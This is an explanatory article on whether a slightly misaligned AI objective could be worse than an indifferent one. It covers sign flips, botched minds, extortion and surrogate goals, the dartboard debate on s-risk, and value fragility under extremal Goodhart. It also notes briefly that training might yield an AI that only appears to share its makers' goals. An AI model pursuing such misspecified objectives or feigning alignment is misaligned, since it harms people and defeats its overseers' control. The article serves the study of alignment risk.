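# Are slightly misaligned AI objectives worse than grossly misaligned ones?

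## What is being compared

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Perfect alignment is hard to achieve, so it matters what partial success would bring. Several writers on AI risk doubt that smaller mistakes would do less damage in very powerful AI, as they do in most technology. Some of them think that a system whose objective is almost right could do more harm than one whose objective has nothing to do with people.

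The question compares two AIs, each powerful enough to remake the world to suit its objective and impossible to correct afterwards. One has nearly the objective its makers intended, with a single mistake in it. The other's only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nearly everyone would choose an AI with exactly the intended objective over either of these, but people disagree about which of the two would be worse to have built.

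The comparison depends heavily on whether people can correct the AI's objective. If they can still notice and fix the mistake, an AI with a slightly wrong objective resembles a company or a ministry with slightly wrong incentives, which is common. Comparing slight and gross misalignment becomes hard when the mistake is permanent.

### Terms

An AI's objective is whatever its choices steer toward. Theorists usually write it as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and they model the AI as taking the action with the highest expected number. When engineers train a system instead of programming it by hand, they don't write its objective into the code, so the system may end up pursuing a proxy objective, an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

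An indifferent AI has an objective that gives no weight, positive or negative, to anything people value. The standard example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual version, everyone dies because human bodies, farms and cities are made of matter that the AI could turn into paperclips.

A near miss is an AI objective that is close to the intended one but wrong in some respect. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, uses the phrase this way in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, and warns that accident investigators use it to mean roughly the opposite. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused injury, illness or damage but did not, such as a brick falling from a scaffold and landing a metre from a worker. In the AI sense, the developers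 narrowly miss the objective they intended, and the harm may be immense.

A perturbation is a small change to an objective, a trait or a gene. Perturbing the intended objective produces a near miss.

### Kinds of error

Objectives can go slightly wrong in different ways, and a little algebra keeps them apart. Suppose that what people value comes in separate parts (happiness, freedom, variety and so on) and that the intended objective simply adds them up:

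V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the amount of one valued thing in the world, and each w is a positive number that sets how much that thing counts.

An objective has a weighting error when it includes everything that matters but gives some of those things the wrong weight, so it trades them off at the wrong rates. For example, suppose a customer wants a cheap, short trip. A travel agent who considers both price and length but gives price too much weight books a nineteen-hour layover to save the customer forty pounds.

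An omission error sets one of the weights to zero. For example, suppose someone gives a caterer the budget, date and number of guests for a dinner but forgets to mention that one guest is allergic to peanuts. The caterer may do everything else well, but whether the dinner goes well depends on luck, because nothing in the order makes peanuts more or less likely to be on the menu.

A reversal error makes a weight in the objective negative, so the AI pursues the opposite of something valued. The essay on Reducing Suffering gives a real example involving written instructions. In 2016 John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email, supposedly from Google, warning that hackers had tried to get into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. One of them, Charles Delavan, called the message "legitimate" in his reply and advised setting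 a new password at once. The attackers got in. Delavan said he had meant to type "illegitimate."

A sign flip, in which every weight changes sign at once, is the extreme case of reversal and the starting point for the argument that near misses are the worst errors. The indifferent AI gives zero weight to all valued things and positive weight to something else, such as paperclips.

The algebra is a simplification, and its assumption that values add is contentious. They may combine more like a product, where variety is worth little without anyone conscious to enjoy it. In that case, a world that lacks one value is worth nothing, however much it has of the rest. Disagreements about near misses are often about whether values add or multiply.

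### Slope, cliff or dip

The comparison can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the size of the error in an AI's objective, from none at the left to total indifference at the right. The vertical axis shows the value of the world that the AI brings about, with the result of the intended objective set at 1 and the result of the indifferent AI at 0.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, used the same zero in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He measured fates worse than death against an AI "quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips", and he called any AI with a worse outcome a hyperexistential risk. The zero is a convention, because how bad a universe of paperclips would be depends on one's ethics and on what an indifferent AI might do to sentient creatures in the process.

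With the two ends fixed, the whole dispute is about the shape of the line between them.

On the *slope*, value falls gradually as the error in an AI's objective grows, and reaches zero only when little of the intended objective remains. A small error therefore produces a world only somewhat worse than the one people wanted. This is the common-sense view, and the one held by people who think a near miss is usually better than indifference.

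On the *cliff* view, value drops at once to the level of indifference and stays there. Yudkowsky gave the view its best-known statement in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. "A single blow and all value shatters", he wrote, though he added that not every blow would do it. All his examples are omission errors, which matters for how far the argument reaches. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* They say a careful designer could in principle build in some tolerance for error, though they expect it to be small. But they deny that a partly or mostly aligned AI would therefore give a partly or mostly acceptable future.

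On the *dip*, value falls below zero and keeps falling, then returns to zero only as the objective loses its last connection with people. The reasoning is that an AI whose objective has nothing to do with minds has little reason to create any, while an AI with a garbled objective about minds may fill the universe with minds whose lives go badly. Delavan's almost-correct reply is a small example. It did harm, whereas a correct answer would have protected Podesta's account and, as the Reducing Suffering essay points out, a gibberish answer would have been harmless.

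Not all writers who take the dip seriously believe that it describes near misses as a whole. In the same essay, Tomasik calls it "not obvious" that near-miss AIs threaten more suffering in total than paperclip AIs, or even than well-aligned ones, and says he has no firm opinion. He is more definite about a different graph, which is easy to confuse with the dip because it also has a single turning point. It plots the risk from near misses against the amount of alignment research that humanity does. With no research, the risk is about zero because nobody has pointed AI toward human values. The risk peaks somewhere between no research and perfect research, where it is zero again. This graph can have a peak even if the cliff is the right picture of outcomes, because half-finished research makes near misses more common whether or not they are worse than paperclip AIs.

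### Two kinds of distance

The phrase "almost right" hides a question about measurement. Right by what ruler?

The distance between two AI systems can be measured by design or by outcome. Design distance is the smallest number of changes to code, data or weights that would turn one system into the other. (Weights here are the numbers inside a trained neural network, not the w's in the sum above.) Outcome distance is how different the worlds are that the two systems would bring about. A small difference in design can produce a very large difference in outcome. Yudkowsky observes that an AI built to maximize human values differs by a single minus sign from one built to minimize them, though their outcomes are as far apart as possible. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34, while another with nearly the same design gets −34.

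AIs with very different designs can also produce nearly the same outcome for people. For example, two companies that share no code or training data might each build an AI, and one might end up with the objective of making paperclips while the other ends up with the objective of making staples. In this example, either AI would wipe out humanity in pursuit of its objective.

A near miss is "close" in the sense that a small change to the system's design, or to the content of its objective, would have put things right. If "close" meant close in outcome, every near miss would produce nearly the intended world by definition, and whether small errors have small effects would not be an open question. A sign flip therefore counts as a near miss, even though the resulting objective is wrong about everything, because the makers wrote down everything people value and got one character wrong.

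No way of measuring misalignment removes all the ambiguity. Forgetting one line in a hand-written program can cause an omission that might take a great deal of skewed data to produce in a trained system. Two people can agree about the outcome of every error and still draw different curves of harm against misalignment, because they space the errors differently along the horizontal axis.

### Average and worst case

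A single line on a graph also leaves out the variation in outcomes among errors of the same size. Giving comfort slightly too much weight relative to adventure and flipping a sign may both be tiny changes to a design, but they would surely lead to very different worlds. Each size of error therefore has a range of possible outcomes, and "near misses are worse" can be a claim about the median outcome, the average, or the worst.

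A rare but very bad outcome can determine whether near misses are better on average than an indifferent AI. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 near misses, 999 lead to a world worth 0.9, nearly as good as intended, and one leads to a world worth −100. The average is about 0.8, well above the indifferent AI's zero. If the one bad case is worth −10,000 instead, the average drops to about −9. The typical near miss is still worth 0.9, but someone who goes by averages should now prefer the indifferent AI.

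So two people can accept the same facts and give opposite answers about which AI is worse. Yudkowsky considers rare, extreme outcomes as well as typical ones. He argues that most simple objectives imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills people. An AI would have to single out particular terrible outcomes to produce something worse, so he thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely. He still wants designers to keep well away from it, because outcomes that bad can be worth avoiding even when their probability is tiny. Researchers who study s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, often reason in the same way. This reasoning is compatible with the view that, for ordinary errors, a smaller error leads to a better outcome. The two sides disagree when one claims that the extreme outcomes are likely enough, given how bad they are, to make slightly misaligned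 AI worse on average.

### Why biology comes into it

Nobody can build a thousand superintelligent AIs, each with a slightly different mistake in its objective, and compare the outcomes. Biologists have done something loosely comparable with living things. They make thousands of small changes to a working organism and measure how well each altered version does. The results cannot settle what an AI would do, but they are data on a question of the same form, and biologists have had a century to build theory about it.

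Geneticists measure how well an organism does by its fitness. Fitness has many definitions (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026, *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*), but a basic one is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to produce over one life cycle. Geneticists often use relative fitness, which sets the normal type at 1 and compares everything else with it.

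A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein, and a mutation is a change in the DNA. An allele is one version of a gene, and a null allele is a version that yields no working product. In the comparison with AI, the normal gene stands for the intended objective, a slightly altered gene for the near miss, and the null allele for indifference. A fitness landscape is a map of genotypes (genetic make-ups) in which similar genotypes lie near each other and height represents reproductive success. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. Ronald Fisher had already developed a simpler mathematical version, now known as Fisher's geometric model, which predicts how small random changes affect a well-adapted organism.

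Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review deep mutational scanning, which can measure the effects of hundreds of thousands of gene variants in parallel. They report that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and that only a small fraction help. On its face, this favours the slope, where small changes have small effects.

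One such scan, *Functional and antigenic characterization of SARS-CoV-2 spike fusion peptide*, uses a scale similar to the one for AIs. It covered 48 positions in the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus, with 19 possible substitutions at each, and scored 893 of the 912 possible changes. The virologists grew a mixed population of mutant viruses in cells for 48 hours, then used DNA sequencing to see which mutants had become more common and which rarer. They set the scale so that silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, averaged 1, and nonsense mutations, which cut the protein short, averaged 0. On the scale for AIs, the intended AI is 1 and the indifferent AI is 0.

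The coronavirus example, however, cannot show whether an altered gene is worse than a missing one, because the virus cannot spread at all without its spike and no altered spike can do worse than that. Biologists can test this only in organisms that survive without the gene, where an altered gene is sometimes more harmful than no gene. *Mutations in Conserved Residues of the C. elegans microRNA Argonaute ALG-1* reports that, in a roundworm, one copy of an altered gene appeared to be "more detrimental than the complete lack" of the protein it normally makes.

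Another weakness of the comparison is that an altered protein only follows its chemistry, while a powerful AI would search for the outcomes that score highest on its altered objective. Because of that search, a small error in the objective could lead to outcomes far from the intended ones. Any result from genetics therefore needs separate support from the study of optimization before we can conclude much about AI from it.

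Fitness also has a minimum of zero, because an organism cannot leave fewer than no offspring. Some biologists measure fitness as the growth rate of a lineage, births minus deaths, which can be negative, but a negative rate means only that the lineage is shrinking toward zero. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1 give a growth rate of 0.1 and an average of two offspring in a lifetime. Swapping the two rates makes the growth rate −0.1, but the average is still half an offspring. Moral value has no such minimum. On most ethical views, a world full of misery is worse than a world with nobody in it, and more misery makes it worse still. Experiments on genes can therefore show whether, and how often, small changes do more harm than outright loss, but not how far below zero the moral value of a near miss in AI might fall.

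## The case that a near miss is worse than indifference

The argument that a near miss is worse than indifference starts from the premise that very few arrangements of matter contain anyone who can suffer. An AI is therefore unlikely to produce many of these arrangements unless minds are useful to it or its objective refers to minds. On this view, the main danger is a near miss in which the objective refers to minds but specifies them incorrectly.

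The idea circulated before it had a name. By May 2012, a forum draft called *The AI design space near the FAI* had argued that nearly friendly AIs could be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never tried to make them friendly. FAI stands for "friendly AI", the older term for an aligned AI. In one of the draft's imagined cases, an AI that truly loves humanity concludes that it should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that makes everyone blissful until they die. The draft compares the pursuit of friendly AI to crossing a minefield with a detector that works by hitting the ground.

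A reader of the draft restated its argument in three steps. As AI designs get closer to friendliness, they could become much worse for people than random AIs that just kill everyone. Because people make mistakes, we will almost certainly build either a bad random AI or a monstrous near-friendly one. So it is not obvious that pushing toward friendliness helps. Another reader rejected the second step, arguing that people are too unreliable to get anywhere near friendliness and are far more likely to build something that just kills them.

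In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said he hoped to learn, among other things, how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones and how much extra work it takes to get past them. Tomasik's essay refers readers to an explanation of near misses that David Althaus wrote in 2014.

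In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor (2016) described a near miss as a case where people who knew the risks tried to get things right and made a mistake. He separated this from cases where an AI does exactly what its makers want and the makers want something bad, such as punishing sinners or ignoring the suffering of animals. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) also warn about that danger in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*. Gloor then compared near misses with uncontrolled AI, whose goals its makers never intended. He noted that the suffering in those scenarios comes from side effects. The AI might run simulations or robot workers that can suffer, but it does not pursue their existence for its own sake. He concluded that near misses "may be worse" than uncontrolled AI in the suffering they produce. He did not treat this as settled, and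 elsewhere in the report he works out what would follow if uncontrolled AI were worse.

There are four main ways in which a near miss could go below zero.

### Reversal

Tomasik's simplest case, in the Reducing Suffering essay, is SignFlip. An AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what human minds can) contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, and people tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray, a particle from space that can corrupt computer memory, then flips the sign of that goal, and the AI tries to minimize V instead. V covers everything people dread as well as everything they want, so its lowest point is a universe full of torment, which is much worse than an empty one. The same accident in an AI told to maximize paperclips would make it prevent them.

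In SignFlip, more careful work on V makes the outcome worse, because the AI can find V's minimum more exactly. In Tomasik's example, someone persuades humanity that insects matter morally, and V comes to include them. If the sign then flips, the AI creates astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches that it would otherwise have had no reason to create.

Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory protects against sign flips caused by cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human sign errors, since he remembers getting physics problems right except for a minus sign. Separate teams could guard against these by specifying the objective independently and comparing results. Programmers have made a sign error in real training at least once, with the language model GPT-2.

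The scenario also assumes that humanity has a single coherent utility function and that an AI stores it in a form with one sign to flip. A smaller reversal requires weaker assumptions, since an AI could have the right sign on almost everything but the wrong one on pain. Tomasik thinks people's values are less likely to drift this far, because human brains are similar and basic instincts rule out the worst changes. An AI without those instincts might understand what its makers meant but have no motive to act on it.

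### Botched minds

Tomasik considers his second case, MisconfiguredMinds, slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but it slightly misinterprets "happy minds" and builds creatures whose abnormal brains give them severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Gloor calls the same failure "miserable creatures". The AI's objective includes humanlike beings and conditions meant to be good for them, but a programming mistake or loophole makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills as much space as it can with beings living in those conditions.

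The damage here comes from the AI getting one part of the objective right and another part wrong. Total welfare is roughly the number of minds multiplied by how well the average life goes. Suppose ten billion people each have a life worth +1. An AI that creates ten trillion minds with lives worth −0.1 each has made a world worth −1 trillion, although each life is only slightly bad. If the AI had also failed to understand "as many as possible" or "minds", it would have done little harm.

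The suffering in MisconfiguredMinds is a by-product, so Tomasik expects it to be vastly less dense than in SignFlip, where suffering is the AI's goal. The total still depends on which minds the AI makes. In his rough calculation, a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power that simulates one human might simulate 28 cows. Anyone who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a human should therefore expect a botched universe of cows to contain more suffering than a botched universe of humans.

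One reason to expect the lives to be bad, and not just strange, is that a good life needs many things to go right together, while a single severe defect, such as constant pain, can ruin it. Random changes to a happy mind's design are therefore more likely to make its life worse than better. But a worse life may still be well worth living, as it is for many people with depression. The argument also depends on the error being large enough to make the lives bad but small enough that the AI still creates minds, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

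Something similar happens among people. Tomasik cites the Buddhist practice of mercy release, in which believers free animals that would otherwise die. Hunters now trap birds to sell to believers for release, then sometimes trap the same birds again, and many are hurt or killed. This trade would not exist if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik still presumes that concern for animals today reduces more suffering than it causes, so the example shows that near-miss harm is possible among people but not that it is typical.

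### Kept alive, but badly

An AI could also value human survival and not much else about human life. *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, a forum post, starts from shard theory, the hypothesis that training gives an AI many separate values, or "shards", which are each active in certain situations and bargain over what the AI does. On this theory, some concern for people is likely to be one of these values without much effort. The post argues that this is bad because most of the things an AI could do to living humans are bad.

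In the post's comments, its writer describes an AI with three shards, which lead it to prevent any death it sees coming, make diamonds when it can, and gain power when it can. The AI works out that it could get more diamonds and more power by removing everyone's arms and legs. This would also prevent some deaths, because people without limbs get into fewer fights and can't jump off bridges. None of the shards makes the AI consider whether people would be happy. Without the first shard, the AI would presumably have killed everyone.

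The post's main human example is the treatment of dying parents. Their children care enough not to end the parents' lives, but not enough to put them ahead of work or leisure, so they send them to hospices that the writer considers torturous. Commenters found the other examples, such as rent ceilings and national borders, unconvincing, and the writer agreed that they were terrible.

One commenter argued that most of the harm in such cases comes from failing to foresee consequences, and that a smarter agent would foresee them better. This answers the policy examples well, but not the diamond-maker, which foresees the consequences and doesn't object to them. Another commenter doubted that the harm of refusing to let suffering people die would outweigh all the good in such a world. The writer held that there would be more suffering than flourishing.

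That answer assumes that most possible worlds with people in them are bad, so an AI that picks one for reasons unrelated to their welfare will probably pick a bad one. This inference fails if the AI gives even modest weight to how people feel, because its choice then depends partly on their welfare. The argument therefore works best when the objective includes human survival but omits wellbeing entirely.

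The writer also guesses that there would be a 40 percent chance of an s-risk if a random human gained godlike power, and perhaps 5 percent if that person's values first went through an idealized process of reflection. Most alignment researchers would be delighted to build an AI that shared their values as closely as a random stranger does, so anyone who accepts the 40 percent figure should find even very near misses alarming.

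### Threats

The last mechanism needs a second powerful agent. Baumann illustrates it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* with Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but wants to survive even more. Bob knows this and threatens to kill her unless she pays him. He chose that threat because of what he believes about her values, and he would have threatened something else if his beliefs had been different.

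An AI could be in Alice's position if it controls valuable resources and has learned human preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from how they behave. A rival AI that wants those resources would look for what the first AI most wants to prevent, and would find violations of human preferences, such as killing people. If the first AI represents human values completely, the most effective threat is the worst outcome those values can describe. Yudkowsky makes the same point, arguing that an AI that holds V and may not be immune to extortion reveals the minimum of V to anyone who wants to threaten it. Disaster follows if the first AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, perhaps so that its next threat is believed. A rival that wanted something from a paperclip AI would instead threaten to destroy paperclips, and nobody would suffer if it did.

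Baumann proposes giving the AI an extra, meaningless aversion for threats to target. Alice might come to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Bob would then threaten to make one. Alice might still give in, but if she didn't, the result would be a harmless ball of metal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and dates Baumann's post to 2017. Baumann lists several unsolved difficulties, including how to convince Bob that Alice's new aversion is real.

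Extortion is an awkward argument against near misses, because an AI with a perfectly aligned objective is at least as exposed to it as one with a slightly wrong objective. The mistake would be in how the AI bargains, not in its objective. Gloor includes such mistakes in a class of near misses he calls "black swans", in which an AI cares about minds in the proper way but has faulty starting beliefs, a faulty picture of what exists, or a faulty decision theory (its rules for choosing between actions). Extortion is therefore a reason not to give an AI a full picture of human values, however accurate, until it can handle threats. Extortion matters less if one AI controls everything within reach, though Gloor considers the possibility that AIs expanding from different civilizations might eventually meet and fight.

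### One in a million

If the worst outcomes are bad enough, they can outweigh the others even when they are very unlikely. Tomasik shows this with a short calculation about whether to build concern for suffering into an AI.

Call the greatest amount of suffering that the reachable universe could contain 1. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of that. If an AI with concern for suffering works as intended, suffering falls to 0. If its sign flips, which happens with probability p, suffering rises to 1. Expected suffering is then

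p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

with the concern built in, against 0.000001 without it. So the concern does more harm than good if a sign flip is likelier than one in a million.

The result arises because there is already far less suffering than there could be, so reducing it would do little good, while maximizing it would do enormous harm. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and several of its inputs are open to doubt. Changing any one of them moves the threshold a long way.

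| Assumption in the calculation | Replaced by | Concern backfires if a flip is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| (none changed) | | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Working concern removes all default suffering | It removes half | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| The default future has a millionth of possible suffering | It has a thousandth | 1 in 1,000 |
| A flipped AI causes all possible suffering | It causes 1 percent of it | 1 in 10,000 |
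| Without the concern, a flip causes no suffering | It causes 90 percent of what is possible | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Only suffering counts | The best future is as good as the worst is bad | 1 in 2 |

The assumption that concern removes all default suffering looks like the weakest, but relaxing it strengthens Tomasik's conclusion. If concern removes only half of that suffering, its benefit halves while the harm from a flip stays the same, so a smaller probability of a flip is enough to outweigh the benefit.

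The size of the default is a guess, and the threshold rises and falls with it. The fifth row matters because an AI without special concern for suffering would probably still have some human values, and reversing those could be nearly as bad. In that case, leaving out the concern provides little protection.

The conclusion depends most on ethics. Someone who cares about happiness as well as suffering has much to gain from an AI that works. If the best possible future is as good as the worst is bad, and the default future is worth about nothing by comparison, building in human values is a good bet unless it is more likely to backfire than to work. If the worst future is 999 times as bad as the best is good, the threshold drops to a one-in-a-thousand chance of backfiring. Tomasik notes that for anyone who wants more of something rare, whether happiness or paperclips, losing the small amount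 that would exist anyway matters little. But an AI told to weigh happiness against suffering would still maximize suffering if its objective were reversed, so people who care about both also have reason to fear a reversal.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between near misses and indifference. The default future becomes the one an indifferent AI would make, and p becomes the share of near misses that are complete reversals. If an indifferent AI causes a millionth of the possible suffering, near misses cause more on average if more than one in a million of them is a complete reversal, even if all the rest cause none. Both numbers are unknown, and estimates of either could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Tomasik draws no firm practical conclusion. He suspects that concern for suffering does good among people who can research these puzzles, but he is less sure that explicitly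 specifying it in an AI would do good.

### Byrnes's dartboard

If the dip is real and some near misses are far worse than a paperclip maximizer, alignment research might seem dangerous, because it moves AI from indifference toward the dip. In 2021 Michael St Jules raised this worry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, and asked why anyone expects AI safety work to prevent more s-risk than it causes.

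Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, replied with a dartboard analogy. The bullseye has a large positive score, since almost everyone wants peace and prosperity and almost nobody wants astronomical suffering. Some other areas of the board, the bad near misses, have very negative scores. A dart that misses the board scores zero. This represents an AI that makes paperclips and is indifferent to whether anything is conscious.

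A little alignment research could be worse than none if AIs would otherwise pursue objectives unrelated to human wishes, because it could turn a complete miss into a near miss. Byrnes thinks AIs will normally get at least near the target without it. Every developer, even one who has never heard of alignment research, wants an AI that does what they want and will try the obvious techniques. He expects these to be good enough to get an AI to pursue something vaguely related to human wishes, but not the right thing. If he is right, better alignment techniques would bring the AI's objective closer to the right one.

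Byrnes limits this to the kind of AI he works on and considers most likely. He grants that in other designs, training could produce an AI that only appears to share its makers' goals and whose real goal could be as random as wanting its field of view to be all white. Developments since 2021 support part of his prediction. Leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing and can discuss suffering in detail, with no special effort by people worried about s-risks. But his argument depends on an AI having a goal about suffering, which is different from being able to describe it.

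St Jules doubted both halves of the reply. He saw a continuum from random goals to fully human ones, and no clear reason why AI would skip the part closest to random. He also wasn't convinced that closer alignment reduces s-risks even when an AI's goals are sure to be at least somewhat human. As an AI's values get closer to ours, it may take more interest in creating sentient beings and have more conflicts with other agents over them. He asked why, if this makes things worse when an AI's values are only loosely like ours, it wouldn't also do so when they are closer.

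His question is about where the bad areas of the dartboard are. If they are mostly near the rim, better aim makes darts less likely to hit them. But measured by design distance, SignFlip is right beside the bullseye, because the AI must represent human values almost perfectly before reversing them can cause the most harm. Extortion also gets worse toward the centre. MisconfiguredMinds and the diamond-maker are probably further out, where the AI has only a rough idea of what makes a life good. Better aim could therefore reduce some of these dangers while increasing others.

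By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less than they had seemed to at first. Byrnes agreed that an AI built to fully share human values would bring two possible sources of s-risk that other AIs lack, sign flips and threats, though he thought sign flips were less of a problem than they sound. He added that safety research includes deciding whether to build such an AI at all. St Jules suggested that teaching AIs human values is risky because it gives them a representation of our worst outcomes. Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed but said that many other factors matter.

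### Who survives a near miss

The dartboard argument concerns how close AIs' objectives come to the intended ones. Another forum exchange, under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, asked what people should expect if they are still alive after powerful AI arrives. One participant thought the most likely future in that case was a single, nearly aligned AI in control and a great deal of suffering, because alignment is hard to get exactly right and narrowly missing it leads to much worse outcomes than missing by more.

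Another participant answered that failed alignment usually kills everyone. The AI may pursue some proxy, such as keeping its reward signal switched on. Because "person" is a complicated concept, the proxy is unlikely to stay tied to it, and the resulting universe has no people. Or an unintended goal-seeking process may arise inside the system and take over, probably with completely alien goals. If misaligned AI rarely leaves survivors and aligned AI always does, then most worlds with survivors have aligned AI.

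This is an application of Bayes' rule. For example, if the chance of alignment is 20 percent and 2 percent of misaligned AIs keep people alive, then people survive under an aligned AI in 20 percent of all cases and under a misaligned one in 1.6 percent (80 percent × 2 percent). The AI is therefore misaligned in only about one in fourteen of the cases where people survive.

The first participant replied that full alignment is a tiny target surrounded by a region of almost-alignment, where people stay alive but can't have some important part of what they value. If the chance of alignment is 0.1 percent and 10 percent of misaligned AIs keep people alive, then about 99 percent of the worlds where people survive are misaligned. That figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the two participants disagreed about both of the numbers that go into it.

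The argument from survival weakens the third mechanism, since it suggests that an AI that values only people's survival would be an unusual failure. It has less force against MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI could kill everyone and then fill space with new minds that suffer, an outcome that could be far worse than an empty world. It doesn't weaken SignFlip, because a reversed AI would have its own reasons for keeping people alive.

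Tomasik considers it "not obvious" whether a near-miss AI would be worse than a paperclip AI, partly because the near-miss AI might share enough human values to rule out the worst suffering. But he thinks SignFlip and similar, more realistic failures could be devastating enough to make near misses the greater danger, even if such failures are very unlikely.

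## The case that nearly all misses are equally bad

In Tomasik's two main cases, an AI gets something wrong about minds and then fills the world with minds. People who hold the cliff view think this could happen but expect it to be rare. They think a mistake in a very powerful AI's objective would usually leave a world with nobody in it, or nothing that people would value, so the size of the mistake would matter little.

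In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that inherits human morals in detail, including the standards by which people revise them. He accepted that a good future need not resemble the present and might fill the galaxy with strange beings whose pursuits we couldn't understand. But he thought that would happen only if something valued variety and discovery enough to create such a galaxy. He has also compared an objective that is 90 percent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted.

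### Three futures with one thing missing

Yudkowsky's first example is a mind without boredom, which replays one excellent experience forever. His second is a mind that knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of them. The third mind has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this last case was possible.

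All three are omission errors, and nobody suffers in any of them. The first two minds are presumably happy. Yudkowsky calls a future that has lost one of these values "null" and compares the loss of human values to a universe tiled with paperclips. That puts these near misses at about zero, level with the indifferent AI.

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss or with happiness that has no contact with reality. These people might consider two of Yudkowsky's three disasters close to the best possible future.

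Yudkowsky made a milder claim in *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and said that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he added that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three, even though it would lack many other human values.

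A superintelligent AI would judge a plan to replay a single experience forever by its own objective, and by that standard nothing is wasted. This answers the common objection that the AI would notice the waste. Another objection is that boredom must be universal because it is useful, since a creature that never tried anything new would miss better food and better places to live. Yudkowsky replies that most possible maximizers would explore only as long as exploring served their objectives. For example, someone new to a town might try every restaurant for a month and then eat at the best one for the rest of their life. Most people wouldn't, because they want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is a peculiarity of human evolution.

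### Omissions and other errors

These examples show how leaving out one important thing could ruin the future, but not that every small error would. Katja Grace has pointed out that they are rather specific kinds of small difference. Yudkowsky has sometimes gone further. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, about a paragraph of text, and says that if you begin to mutate it, the value that the AI creates "falls off rapidly". This covers random errors of every kind, though it describes a rapid decline in value more than a sudden, total loss.

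A small calculation shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose that a good future needs both joy and variety, and that its value is their product:

V = v₁ × v₂

Suppose value is the amount of joy multiplied by the amount of variety, and an AI has one unit of resources to divide between them. The best division is half and half, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the AI's objective omits variety, it puts everything into joy, and the value drops to 1 × 0 = 0, as in Yudkowsky's cliff.

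Now suppose the AI values both but weights them wrongly, and maximizes v₁^0.6 × v₂^0.4. It divides its resources 60 to 40, and the result is worth 0.24, or 96 percent of the best possible. Even if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is worth 36 percent of the best. Value falls gradually as the weighting error grows, even though value is still a product and the AI still optimizes as hard as it can.

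But if the AI has nearly the right weights and adds joy and variety instead of multiplying them, it might maximize 0.51v₁ + 0.49v₂. Every unit of resources then scores slightly more when it goes to joy, so the AI puts all of them into joy and the value is zero again. An objective can therefore include everything that matters, with almost the right weights, and still do as badly as one that leaves something out.

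### The argument from extreme optimization

The general argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument he has seen.

Call the true utility function V and the slightly wrong one U. In familiar situations the two rise and fall together, so an option that scores well on U is usually good. A powerful AI searches a far larger range of options, and most of them are unlike anything in ordinary life. If the correlation between U and V breaks down there, then knowing that an option has the highest possible U tells us nothing about its V. The best estimate is the average over all options:

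E[V | U is at its maximum] ≈ E[V]

A random arrangement of matter contains no people, happy or unhappy, so the average is about zero. The size of the original error doesn't appear in the formula, so if the argument works, small and large errors lead to equally worthless futures.

But the argument works only if the correlation disappears completely, and Carlsmith says its defenders would have to explain much more about when and why that happens. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he writes that he has not yet seen anyone work out the justification rigorously.

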